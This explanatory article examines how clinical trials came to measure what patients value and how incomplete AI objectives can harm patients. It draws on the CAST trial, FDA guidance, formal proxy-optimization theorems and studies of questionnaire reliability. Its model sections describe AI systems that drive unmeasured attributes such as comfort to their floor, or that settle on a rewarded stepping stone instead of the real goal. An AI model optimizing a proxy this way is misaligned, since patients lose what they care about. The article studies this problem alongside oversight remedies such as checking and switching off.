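# Patient values and the choice of what an AI is optimized for

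## How medicine came to measure what patients care about

Patient values are how much a person cares about the different effects of an illness and its treatment, such as living longer, being free of pain or managing at home. In artificial intelligence (AI), an objective is the quantity that developers train or set a system to maximize. When an AI system recommends a treatment, ranks patients for care or answers a medical question, its objective determines which effects count and by how much. Developers need data for an objective, but the outcomes that are easiest to record, such as death or a hospital admission, cover only part of what patients care about. Medical researchers faced the same difficulty in deciding what a clinical trial should measure, and over several decades they added patients' own reports to the older measures.

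Suppose a 70-year-old woman with advanced cancer can choose between two reasonable treatments. Treatment A gives people like her about 24 months on average, much of it with nausea, exhaustion and hospital stays. Treatment B gives about 18 months, most of it at home and fairly comfortable. An AI system that scores treatments by expected survival would recommend A. Telling it how she feels about nausea or being at home wouldn't change the recommendation, because the score includes neither.

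She needs to decide how much a month on A is worth to her compared with a month on B. Since 18 is three quarters of 24, B is better for her if a month on A is worth less than three quarters of a month on B, and A is better if it is worth more. This assumes that the value of each month simply adds up, which not everyone would accept. Maximizing survival treats a month on A and a month on B as equally valuable for every patient. Whoever picked that objective had already made the choice for her, quite possibly without realizing it.

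### Endpoints, reports and preferences

An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that researchers analyse to answer a trial's question. A hard endpoint is an outcome they can record with little judgement, and death is the clearest example. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients experience. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gave blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering it does not immediately improve how a person feels or functions, but trials had amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so makers of new blood pressure drugs needed to show only that the pressure fell.

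Some surrogates have weaker support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish a glossary that grades surrogates by their evidence, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016). In it, a surrogate is "validated" if strong clinical data link an effect on the measurement to a specific benefit, and "reasonably likely" if it has a good biological or epidemiological rationale but not yet the clinical data. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a "reasonably likely" surrogate, and has required further trials afterwards to confirm the benefit.

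A patient-reported outcome is a report on symptoms, function or wellbeing that comes from the patient without anyone else's interpretation, for example a daily rating of pain from 0 to 10. An interviewer may collect it, as long as they record only the patient's answers. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group points out that only patient reports can measure a symptom that the patient alone knows about.

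A preference-sensitive decision, such as the choice between A and B, is a choice between medically reasonable options where the best one depends on how the patient weighs their effects. Whether to treat bacterial meningitis with antibiotics is rarely a preference-sensitive decision, because antibiotics are the best option for nearly everybody, however they weigh the effects.

Patient reports do not settle preference-sensitive decisions. Suppose the woman would rate her exhaustion at 7 out of 10 on treatment A and 3 on treatment B. Those ratings don't measure how many months of life she would give up to be less exhausted. Another patient with identical ratings might take A without hesitation in order to see a grandchild born. Finding out what people would trade requires a different kind of question.

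The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Congress amended it a year later, distinguishes the impact of a disease or therapy on patients' lives from patients' preferences about treatment, and includes both in "patient experience data". In practice the FDA has done much more with data on impact than with data on preferences. For the FDA's *Assessment of the Use of Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton searched the agency's reviews of 315 new drugs and biological products approved between February 2021 and December 2025. About 230 of the reviews mentioned patient experience data. Of those, 80% cited patient-reported outcomes from the manufacturer and 1.3%, or about three reviews, cited a study of patient preferences. The count probably understates the influence of preference studies, since FDA staff told the firm that such studies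 can shape the choice of endpoints years before an application arrives, and the final review may not reflect that. The ICH E22 guideline, which gives international guidance on how to run preference studies, was still a draft when the FDA asked for comments on it in February 2026.

### Where an AI system's objective comes from

Most clinical prediction tools learn from past cases, each with some inputs (age, diagnoses, laboratory results) and a recorded outcome, called the label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error between its predictions and the labels. If the label is death within a year, the model sorts people by their risk of dying, and two patients at equal risk get equal scores even if one of them is in constant pain. The label starts to work as an objective when a hospital uses these scores, which are not recommendations in themselves, to decide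 who gets extra care.

Other systems learn from a reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The developers write a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the system learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that brings the highest expected total. A system for adjusting drug doses in intensive care might receive +1 when a patient leaves hospital alive and −1 when a patient dies. A patient who recovers fully and a patient who never walks again would both count as +1. The developers could add a term for walking, but they would have to decide how large to make it relative to the term for death, the same trade-off the woman with cancer faced.

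Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. Developers commonly train them further on human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

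1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)),

so that equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a preference about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Other AI models, working from written principles, can take over some of the rating.

With ratings, nobody has to write down what makes a good answer, a large advantage in medicine, where nobody could write a complete list. But the rater judges words on a screen, usually within minutes, and is seldom the person who will live with the treatment. A confident recommendation of treatment A may well win the comparison regardless of what the patient would have wanted. Developers can also combine these methods in one system, using ratings to shape the style of an answer and a recorded label to train the risk estimate inside it.

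### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known warning about convenient measures comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats starting in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely because they believed fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

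The belief had critics at the time. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of how the FDA came to accept suppression of extra heartbeats as sufficient evidence for approving a drug. The FDA and drug companies jointly organized a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could use this surrogate. The cardiologist who led the panel had company support, and most of the speakers favoured the surrogate, which was also cheaper. The FDA accepted it, although several of its own members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients. Holman's account is one reading of events, and Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that it is right.

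The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the guess. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient to see whether they worked on the surrogate. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients into this phase, and in 1,727 of them (75%), one of three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia. Only those patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. By the measure doctors were using, the treatment had therefore already worked for every patient in the comparison.

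The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died over an average of 10 months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (7.7% against 3.0%, a relative risk of 2.5, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, reported in Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

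Extra heartbeats did predict death, but nobody had shown that suppressing them with these drugs would prevent it, as had been shown for lowering blood pressure. The same distinction applies to any AI system that learns from records, because a measurement can predict an outcome very well in past data and still be a bad target to optimize. A system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have prescribed encainide and flecainide and earned a high reward.

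CAST is a reason to distrust surrogate endpoints, although it is sometimes told as a story about listening to patients. A count of deaths, which is a hard endpoint, revealed the drugs' harm, and a system that maximized survival on the trial's data would have avoided those drugs. The argument for asking patients has to rest on the fact that a record of deaths, however accurate, contains nothing about how people lived in the meantime.

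### Questionnaires and the regulators

Researchers had meanwhile been building questionnaires to fill that gap by measuring health-related quality of life, meaning how a person's health affects their physical, mental and social life. Several of the standard ones date from the early 1990s: the SF-36, with 36 questions on health and daily functioning; the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression; and the QLQ-C30, with 30 questions for people with cancer. Standard questionnaires let researchers compare trials and gave companies evidence they could submit to regulators.

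FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) is a guidance on when a manufacturer may use patient reports to support a claim on a drug's label. The guidance is not binding, but companies have good reason to follow it. The agency advised using patient reports for anything that the patient knows best, and asked for the same amount and kind of evidence as for any other claim. It also said that developers of a questionnaire should document that patients from the target population contributed to it.

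Under the guidance, evidence of improved symptoms supports a claim only about those symptoms, not a claim that patients function better or feel better psychologically. The FDA explained that broad claims often fail because a general score may not separate a drug's benefits from its side effects. That is a defect for regulators who want to know whether a drug works, but the woman choosing between A and B might see it differently, since she gets the relief and the side effects together.

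The FDA also described two model trials that give patient reports different priority. In the first, a drug is meant to treat "Disease X". The primary endpoint is a physiological effect, and a symptom diary is one of the secondary endpoints. Success on the diary counts only if the trial first succeeds on the primary endpoint. In the second, a drug is meant only to treat the symptoms of "Disease Y", and the patients' symptom score is the primary endpoint.

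After the Cures Act, the FDA began a series of four further guidances on patient-focused drug development. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026) gives their dates. The first, on whom to ask, became final in June 2020, the second, on how to find out what matters to patients, in February 2022, and the third, on choosing or building the measure, in October 2025. The fourth, on turning the measure into an endpoint, had been a draft since April 2023 and was still a draft in April 2026.

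The third guidance, FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), adopts the definition of clinical benefit as "a positive effect on how an individual feels, functions, or survives". The FDA asks sponsors to first choose an aspect of feeling or functioning in daily life that matters to patients, and then look for a way to measure it. The measure can be a patient questionnaire, a clinician's rating, observations by a parent or carer, or a test such as a six-minute walk. The agency discourages having somebody else answer as if they were the patient. When patients cannot speak for themselves, it prefers that an observer report only visible behaviour.

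Even a process designed around patients' priorities leaves some of them out of the objective. The FDA's diagram of how daily activities map onto measures includes two activities that matter to patients but that the trial will not assess. A footnote also limits the guidance to how patients feel or function, so survival is still measured as before.

### How far the practice has spread

In *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, Kuharic, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the spread by using a program to search 475,844 trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, the main public registry, for a long list of established questionnaires.

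| Registered trials that included a listed patient-reported measure | 2008 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in adults | 12.7% (1,783) | 23.5% (7,808) |
| Trials in children | 8.0% (231) | 17.7% (1,118) |

In 2017, the EQ-5D overtook the SF family of questionnaires as the most common general measure. Kuharic and colleagues suggest that it may lead because it is endorsed by health technology assessment bodies, the agencies that advise on whether a treatment is worth paying for.

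The search program correctly identified 96% of the trials that used the measures and correctly excluded 97% of those that did not. If those rates held in every year, the true adult figures would be nearer 10% and 22%, so classification errors do not explain the rise. The more serious limit is that the registry records what sponsors said they planned to measure. Kuharic and colleagues could not tell from it whether the trials administered the questionnaires properly or whether the answers affected any decision.

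Over three quarters of adult trials registered in 2023 still listed none of these measures, and those that did generally kept their other endpoints too. FDA guidance on patient reports in cancer trials covers drugs meant to lengthen survival, shrink tumours or delay their growth. It excludes treatments that improve only symptoms or function, with no evidence of action against the cancer, because it considers them supportive care. Cancer trials added patient reports but kept measuring survival and tumours, so a single trial can now give conflicting results.

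Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2023), in *The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials*, reviewed registered trials of AI health technologies and found that these trials used patient-reported measures less than clinical trials as a whole. In 24 of them, the AI model took patients' answers as an input. A model can do this without having those answers as its objective. For example, it can use a patient's pain score only to predict more accurately when the patient will die.

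## Formal models of an objective that leaves something out

An AI system that uses pain scores only to predict death gains nothing by reducing or increasing pain. Whether its patients end up in more pain depends on what the system sacrifices to pursue its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of a machine with an incomplete objective and worked out when optimizing that objective leaves people worse off.

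### A person, a machine and limited resources

The person in the model cares about L attributes of the world and would always like more of each. Her utility is a single number that measures how good a state of the world is for her, based on all L attributes. The machine has a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for her utility that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The rest are omitted attributes. Resources are limited, and once they run out, the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. From some starting point, the machine changes the world step by step until its proxy objective is as high as possible.

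Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If comfort, which the machine's objective omits, were still slightly above its floor, the machine could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes. That would raise the objective, so the machine could not have settled yet.

This proof doesn't assume that the machine is hostile to comfort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it also doesn't show that the person is worse off, because she may have gained more than she lost.

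### A medical version with invented numbers

The paper's example is a system that recommends online content, but the same arithmetic applies to medicine. Suppose a patient cares equally about survival, lab results, comfort and independence, so her utility is the sum of the four scores. All the numbers here are invented. No score can fall below 0, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so each further point on a score uses up more of that 100 than the point before. She starts at 3 for survival, 3 for lab results, and about 6.4 each for comfort and independence. The system's objective is the sum of her survival and lab scores. The table shows her scores, assuming that survival and lab results rise together while comfort and independence fall together.

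| Survival and lab results (each) | Comfort and independence (each) | System's objective | Patient's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system helps her, because gaining a point of survival takes away only about half a point of comfort. By the time every score is 5, the exchange is one for one, and from there on her utility falls. When survival has reached 7 and comfort is down to 1, she would lose comfort at a rate of seven points for each further point of survival. The objective rises the whole way, so it gives the system no signal of where she would want to stop. The final step in the table adds 0.14 to the objective and lowers her utility by nearly 1.9. Full optimization leaves her worse off than if the system had done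 nothing.

A sicker patient might still be better off with the system. If she started at 3 on all four scores, for a total of 12, full optimization would raise her total to 14.1, although 20 was possible. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) makes the general point that, in this model, optimizing an incomplete objective can be better than doing nothing if things are bad enough to begin with.

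### How low utility can go

The floors at 0 limited the damage in the example to 14.1. Theorem 2 deals with lower floors and depends on a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the condition applies to the set of states that are at least that good and that the resources allow, ignoring the floors. Roughly, the set is compact if going far enough in any direction leads to states that the resources don't allow or that fall below that level of utility.

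Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if compactness holds at every level of utility, there is no limit to the possible harm. For any level of utility, however terrible, and any omitted attribute, full optimization brings the person down to that level or below it if the attribute's floor is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the objective names and whatever method the machine uses. They also proved that the guarantee fails without compactness. When compactness holds, the reason is typically diminishing returns, which make a trade that was worthwhile at first steadily worse.

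The squares rule only makes sense for scores of 0 or more, so a smaller example from Neth is more useful here. It has two attributes, x and y, limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and utility is x + y. If y has a floor of 0, a machine that maximizes x alone ends with x and utility both at about 4.25. If the floor is lowered to −10, the machine raises x by only 0.07, to about 4.32, and utility drops to about −5.7.

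Neth objects that the theorem applies only if some floor is low enough, and in a real case it might not be. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility with a lowest possible value. This is awkward for medicine, where most ways of scoring health have a worst score. Neth proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance", which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. By Theorem 1, full optimization must then leave the person worse off than she started.

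The patient who began at 18.8 meets this condition. With comfort at 0, she could get at most about 5.8 on each of the other three scores, or 17.3 in total. Any objective that omits comfort would therefore harm her in the end, even if it handled the other three scores perfectly. To apply Actual Balance, a doctor could ask her whether she would give up all her comfort for the best possible result on everything else. If she wouldn't, no system acting on her behalf should fully optimize an objective that omits comfort.

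### When an omission does little harm

Sometimes improving the measured attribute also improves the omitted one. A drug that shrinks a tumour pressing on a nerve may lengthen life and relieve pain, so a system that chose it for survival alone would also relieve the pain. The two attributes conflict only once the system has run out of improvements of this kind.

Other cases involve a trade-off, but a weak one. Neth gives an example in which x and y can add up to at most 5, utility is x + 2y, and the machine maximizes y. Each point of y displaces a point of x but adds twice as much utility, so maximizing y also maximizes utility, even though it reduces x to its minimum. Similarly, an objective that left out side effects would usually lead to the same antibiotic prescription for bacterial meningitis as one that included them.

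Somebody else may also be protecting the omitted attribute. If hospital rules kept the patient's comfort and independence from falling below 4, the system in the example would stop at about 5.8 for survival and lab results. Her utility would then be 19.7, which is better than at the start, with no change to the objective. Stopping early has the same effect, as the table shows, provided someone knows when to stop.

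An objective can also go wrong without any trade-off, because the measure contains error. Goodhart's law is the common saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether the law holds depends on how common extreme errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors related to the goal.

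In the "benign" case, the measure is true benefit plus an error, both follow bell curves, and benefit varies more than the error does. If benefit has a variance of 4 and an unrelated error has a variance of 1, then treatments that score above some high threshold *m* have an average true benefit of about 0.8*m*, so higher scores still indicate better treatments on average. In another example, extreme errors are far more common than on a bell curve, and large errors tend to accompany small benefits. There, the average true benefit falls towards zero as the threshold rises, because the highest scores almost always result from extreme errors. A developer choosing the top-scoring treatment out of thousands would want to know which case applies, but can't tell from the measure's average accuracy.

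### Adding more to the objective

Putting every attribute into the objective does not fully solve this problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studied machines whose objectives include everything the person cares about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Such a machine does end in a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls, but many states meet that condition, and some are much worse for the person than others. Cross and colleagues proved that for every such state, there is an objective that counts every attribute positively and still leads there.

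Suppose the system now counts all four of the invented patient's scores, but wrongly gives survival and lab results twice the weight of comfort and independence. Full optimization takes her scores to about 6.3, 6.3, 3.2 and 3.2, and her utility is 19.0, slightly better than at the start. With three times the weight, she ends at 6.7, 6.7, 2.2 and 2.2, and her utility is 17.9, which is worse than at the start. These thresholds apply only to this example, but they suggest that including comfort helps little unless someone can find out fairly accurately how much it matters to her. Cross and colleagues show that harmful weightings exist, but not how likely a developer is to end up with one.

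Most patients care about a lab result because of what it leads to, but the example also treated lab results as good in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that can pursue either a real goal or a stepping stone towards it. The goal is worth a large reward M, and the stepping stone should earn nothing extra. If the developers mistakenly attach a reward of M/20 to the stepping stone, a machine that maximizes its average reward stays there forever. Moving on to the real goal would earn M, but the machine would then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, and its average would fall below M/20. Developers of systems that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, run a similar risk if they reward good blood test results along the way as well as survival.

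### Two remedies and their assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the objective refer to the full state of the world by requiring the machine to keep every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. But they expect it to remain hard for the machine to reliably detect and avoid changes in attributes that nobody has listed for it.

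The rule can also be too cautious. The patient who starts with a utility of 18.8 has no spare resources, so a system that can't change her comfort or independence cannot improve anything. The rule works well for the sicker patient, who starts at 3 on every score. Her survival and lab results could both rise to 6.4 while her comfort and independence stayed at 3, raising her utility from 12 to 18.8.

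Their other remedy is to update the objective as the machine runs. A person checks on the machine at regular intervals and can keep the objective, replace it or switch the machine off. Checking alone is not enough, because the machine might destroy a great deal of comfort for a tiny gain in survival between two checks. Switching such a machine off immediately gives the best guaranteed outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the gain in its objective requires. They also assume that it changes the world slowly relative to how fast people can react, and that returns never increase.

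Under those assumptions, the person should name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility she would get from spending slightly more resources on each. In the medical example, survival and lab results are the most sensitive attributes at the start, so the system's objective was right at that point. When every score reaches 5, all four sensitivities are equal and optimization should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the remedies. At each check, the person names only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the system keeps the others unchanged. This reaches the best possible state but requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

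Neth objects that anyone able to measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. That seems right for a system that learns from hospital records alone. But a patient may be able to tell her doctor that she would now rather have more comfort than more survival, which is some of the information the remedy requires. Neth instead suggests optimizing the best available proxy and stopping if things seem to be getting worse overall, which requires less information. This doesn't guarantee improvement, since things might get worse from the first step. It also suits an operation less well than a drug that the patient can stop taking.

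### Paying people for the measurable part of a job

Economists had studied the same difficulty with employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not cover.

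In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides effort among tasks and the employer can measure only some of the results. Much depends on whether the tasks are substitutes, so that effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, or complements, so that it makes the other easier. With substitutes, strong pay for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. With complements, it brings more of both. For two tasks, one of them impossible to measure, and an employee who doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measured task comes to

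α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how fast each task gets harder as the employee does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the employee does more of it. With invented values of 1 for both B₁ and B₂ and 0.5 for the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, the best rate is 0.5. If B₂ is 3 instead, the rate falls to −0.5, and the employer should penalize success on the measured task. If B₂ is 1 but the tasks are complements, with a ratio of −0.5, the rate rises to 1.5.

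They also proved that a fixed wage with no bonus is best when the job is worthless without its unmeasured part and the employee can shift effort freely between the parts. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Reinforcement learning has no counterpart to this assumption, because a system that receives no reward has nothing to learn from.

Another of their results may transfer better. They found that employers should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A hospital could apply this by having an AI system estimate survival under each treatment and leaving the patient and her doctor to weigh survival against everything else.

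### Very capable systems

The closest equivalent of a weak bonus is a limit on how hard a system optimizes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason for such a limit in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about people's values a fixed objective must contain before an extremely capable system can safely maximize it. The system in their model knows its environment well enough to find the best-scoring outcome it can reach. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold, which can be no higher than what a system would achieve by acting with no knowledge.

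Marklund and colleagues prove a minimum for the information, in bits, that developers must supply. It is the product of two quantities, which in typical cases correspond to the bits needed to identify one safe outcome and the number of safe outcomes the developers would have to identify. The second number is large because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the system needs alternatives. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes for a single outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, which is more information than anyone could supply. Acting at random is safe under their conditions because doing great damage takes skill.

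This result goes further than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's in one way, because it doesn't depend on dividing the world into attributes and leaving some out. Marklund and colleagues also give a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information the developers can supply, some objective combined with a limited amount of optimization improves on the starting point. This is the same rise and fall as in the table, and again the theorem doesn't establish where the peak is.

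The minimum depends on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, which is a poor fit for patients. Someone who found nausea unbearable on one drug will probably mind it on the next, so a few answers from her could cover a great many outcomes. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting outcomes within a group share one value, and argue that the requirement would stay very large, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help predict another's. They leave it to future work whether updating the objective would avoid the problem. The result probably matters more for systems that act freely in the world than for a tool that ranks five approved drugs, because even the tool's worst recommendation is an approved drug.

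### The size of the trade-offs

None of these models contains a measurement from a real patient. The rise and fall in the table came from the rule about squares, and a different rule would have changed the result. If the rule instead capped the sum of the four scores at 18.8, giving up a point of comfort would always add exactly one point to survival or lab results. Full optimization would leave the patient's utility at 18.8, even with her comfort at 0. If each point gained in survival or lab results took away two points of comfort or independence, the system would harm her from its first step.

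Theorem 1 holds under all three rules, so a developer cannot use it to determine which of them a particular treatment resembles. As Neth notes, the theorems also do not show how soon the harm would begin, because they describe only where optimization ends. Measuring how much comfort patients give up for an extra month of survival requires trials that record both in the same patients, and only the patients can decide how much weight each should get.

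## Studies of how well patient reports measure health

Researchers can weigh comfort against survival in a trial only if they record comfort as a number, usually a questionnaire score. The European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), which also runs cancer trials, publishes a 30-question cancer questionnaire called the QLQ-C30. Researchers have tested it for more than thirty years, and their results give a fair idea of what an AI system could learn from a questionnaire score.

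### From interviews to a score

EORTC now develops questionnaires in four phases. Researchers collect issues that might matter to patients, turn them into questions, try the questions out in several countries, and finally test the questionnaire in a large international group. A team working on lymphoma started with 75 issues, interviewed 245 patients and 80 health professionals, and drafted 38 questions. After trying the draft out on 337 patients, the team kept 27 questions for people with Hodgkin lymphoma. In *Why do we need modules?*, EORTC advises some caution with questionnaires that have not completed the final phase.

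The QLQ-C30 began differently, with oncologists and researchers agreeing on its content and patients only testing it. In *Content validity of the EORTC quality of life questionnaire QLQ-C30*, Cocks, Wells and colleagues (2023) checked whether the experts had missed anything. They interviewed 113 people being treated for cancer in Europe and the United States, who first talked freely about their symptoms and daily lives and then went through the questionnaire. It already covered the 13 experiences that patients raised most often, including tiredness and pain. At least 90% of the patients asked about each question understood it.

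Thirty-seven patients mentioned trouble with stairs, 15 mentioned numbness and seven mentioned effects on their sex lives, none of which the QLQ-C30 covers. Cocks and colleagues did not recommend adding general questions, because a longer questionnaire is more work for sick people and EORTC offers extra questions that researchers can add. But if the QLQ-C30 were an AI system's only objective, that objective would omit the lasting numbness in the hands and feet that some chemotherapy drugs cause.

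Patients answer most questions on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). The rules in *Scoring the EORTC QLQ-C30 version 3.0* turn the answers into 15 separate scores from 0 to 100. Suppose the woman choosing between treatments A and B answers 3 for needing rest, 2 for feeling weak and 4 for being tired. Her average is 3, and her fatigue score is

(3 − 1) / 3 × 100 ≈ 67,

where the 3 below the line is the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. A high symptom score is bad. For functions such as walking or working, the rules reverse the scale so that a high score is good. Two more questions, with answers from 1 to 7, ask about overall health and quality of life and make up the global score.

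The scoring rules give every question in a scale equal weight, so feeling weak counts as much as being tired. They set no weights for comparing one scale with another.

### Validity, responsiveness and important differences

A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Researchers can't measure a patient's fatigue directly, so they check whether the scores vary as expected. In *The European Organization for Research and Treatment of Cancer QLQ-C30*, Aaronson, Ahmedzai and colleagues (1993) gave the questionnaire to 305 people with inoperable lung cancer in 13 countries, before and during treatment. Most of the scores differed clearly between patients with good and poor performance status, a standard rating of how active a person can be. They also differed by weight loss and treatment side effects.

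A measure must also be responsive, meaning able to detect real change. When patients' performance status improved or worsened, their scores for fatigue, physical function and global quality of life moved in the expected direction. However, patients' answers to the questions on the work and household activities scale were not consistent enough with each other to meet the study's minimum standard, and EORTC later revised that scale.

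This evidence is slightly circular, because performance status is usually a clinician's judgement, and one reason to ask patients is that clinicians miss things.

A real change in a score can be too small to matter to patients, so researchers estimate the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients consider important. In 1998 the oncologist David Osoba and colleagues estimated it for the QLQ-C30 by asking cancer patients how much they had changed since an earlier questionnaire. Scores had typically changed by 5 to 10 points for patients who felt "a little" better or worse, and by 10 to 20 for those who felt moderately better or worse. For the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, researchers commonly use 5 points as the minimal important difference.

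The most detailed advice on using such thresholds comes from SISAQOL-IMI, a consortium of 41 organisations that includes regulators, drug companies, universities and patient groups. *SISAQOL-IMI consensus-based guidelines to design, analyse, interpret, and present patient-reported outcomes* (Amdal, Falk and colleagues, 2025) sets out its 146 recommendations for cancer trials. The consortium prefers thresholds based on an outside reference point that matters to patients, such as their own judgement of whether they have changed, over thresholds calculated from the spread of the scores. It also wants researchers to distinguish a threshold for change in one patient from a threshold for a difference between groups. People often confuse the two, which matters because measurement error affects them differently.

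### The error in a single score

Test-retest reliability is how closely a person's answers agree when researchers ask the same questions again and nothing relevant has changed. Hjermstad and colleagues (1995), in *Test-retest study of the European Organization for Research and Treatment of Cancer*, tested the QLQ-C30 questionnaire on Norwegian outpatients who had been off treatment for at least three months. Among the 190 patients who completed it twice, four days apart, the two sets of global scores had a correlation of 0.85.

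Roughly speaking, 85% of the variation in these scores comes from lasting differences between patients and 15% from chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of one score is

20 × √(1 − 0.85) ≈ 7.7 points.

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 15 points either way, so a patient who scores 60 could plausibly have a true score between 45 and 75. This is less serious than it sounds, because the global score is so coarse that ticking 5 instead of 4 on one of its two questions moves it by 8.3 points.

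Changes in a patient's score are harder to detect because both scores contain error. The margin of error for the difference between two scores from the same patient is about 21 points. A patient could get worse by 10 points, enough for most people to notice, but the questionnaire could not reliably distinguish this from chance. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, however, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 20 × √(2/200), or 2 points, so a 10-point difference between the groups would be unmistakable.

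Hjermstad and colleagues studied patients during a quiet period in their illness. *Responsiveness of EORTC QLQ-C30, QLQ-CR38 and FACT-C quality of life questionnaires* reports on 34 people with colorectal cancer who felt stable during chemotherapy. Their global scores agreed much less well between assessments than those of Hjermstad's patients. Agreement was also low on average across the six groups of patients in *Temporal stability of quality of life assessments in cancer patients*, although some patients' health may have changed between the two assessments. *Translation and validation of European organization for research and treatment of cancer* and *Testing Psychometric Properties of the Standard Chinese Version*, which test the Moroccan and Chinese versions, report higher agreement. All margins in the table assume a standard deviation of 20.

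| Patients | Reliability of the global score | 95% margin for one score |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese version, 36 breast cancer patients | 0.93 | ±10 |
| Norwegian outpatients off treatment | 0.85 | ±15 |
| Moroccan version | 0.76 | ±19 |
| Average of six groups of cancer patients | 0.44 | ±29 |
| Colorectal cancer patients on chemotherapy | 0.33 | ±32 |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.59. Careless answers are unlikely to explain it, because the same patients' physical function scores had a reliability of 0.87. They also answered the FACT-C, another colorectal cancer questionnaire, and all but one of its scales had a reliability above 0.60. Global quality of life may vary from week to week during chemotherapy, or be harder to rate than walking.

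Chance error matters less for training an AI system than these margins suggest. If the error is unrelated to the treatment, it averages out over thousands of records, and the system can still learn which treatment leads to better scores on average. It needs about 18% more patients at a reliability of 0.85 than it would with perfect scores, and about three times as many at 0.33.

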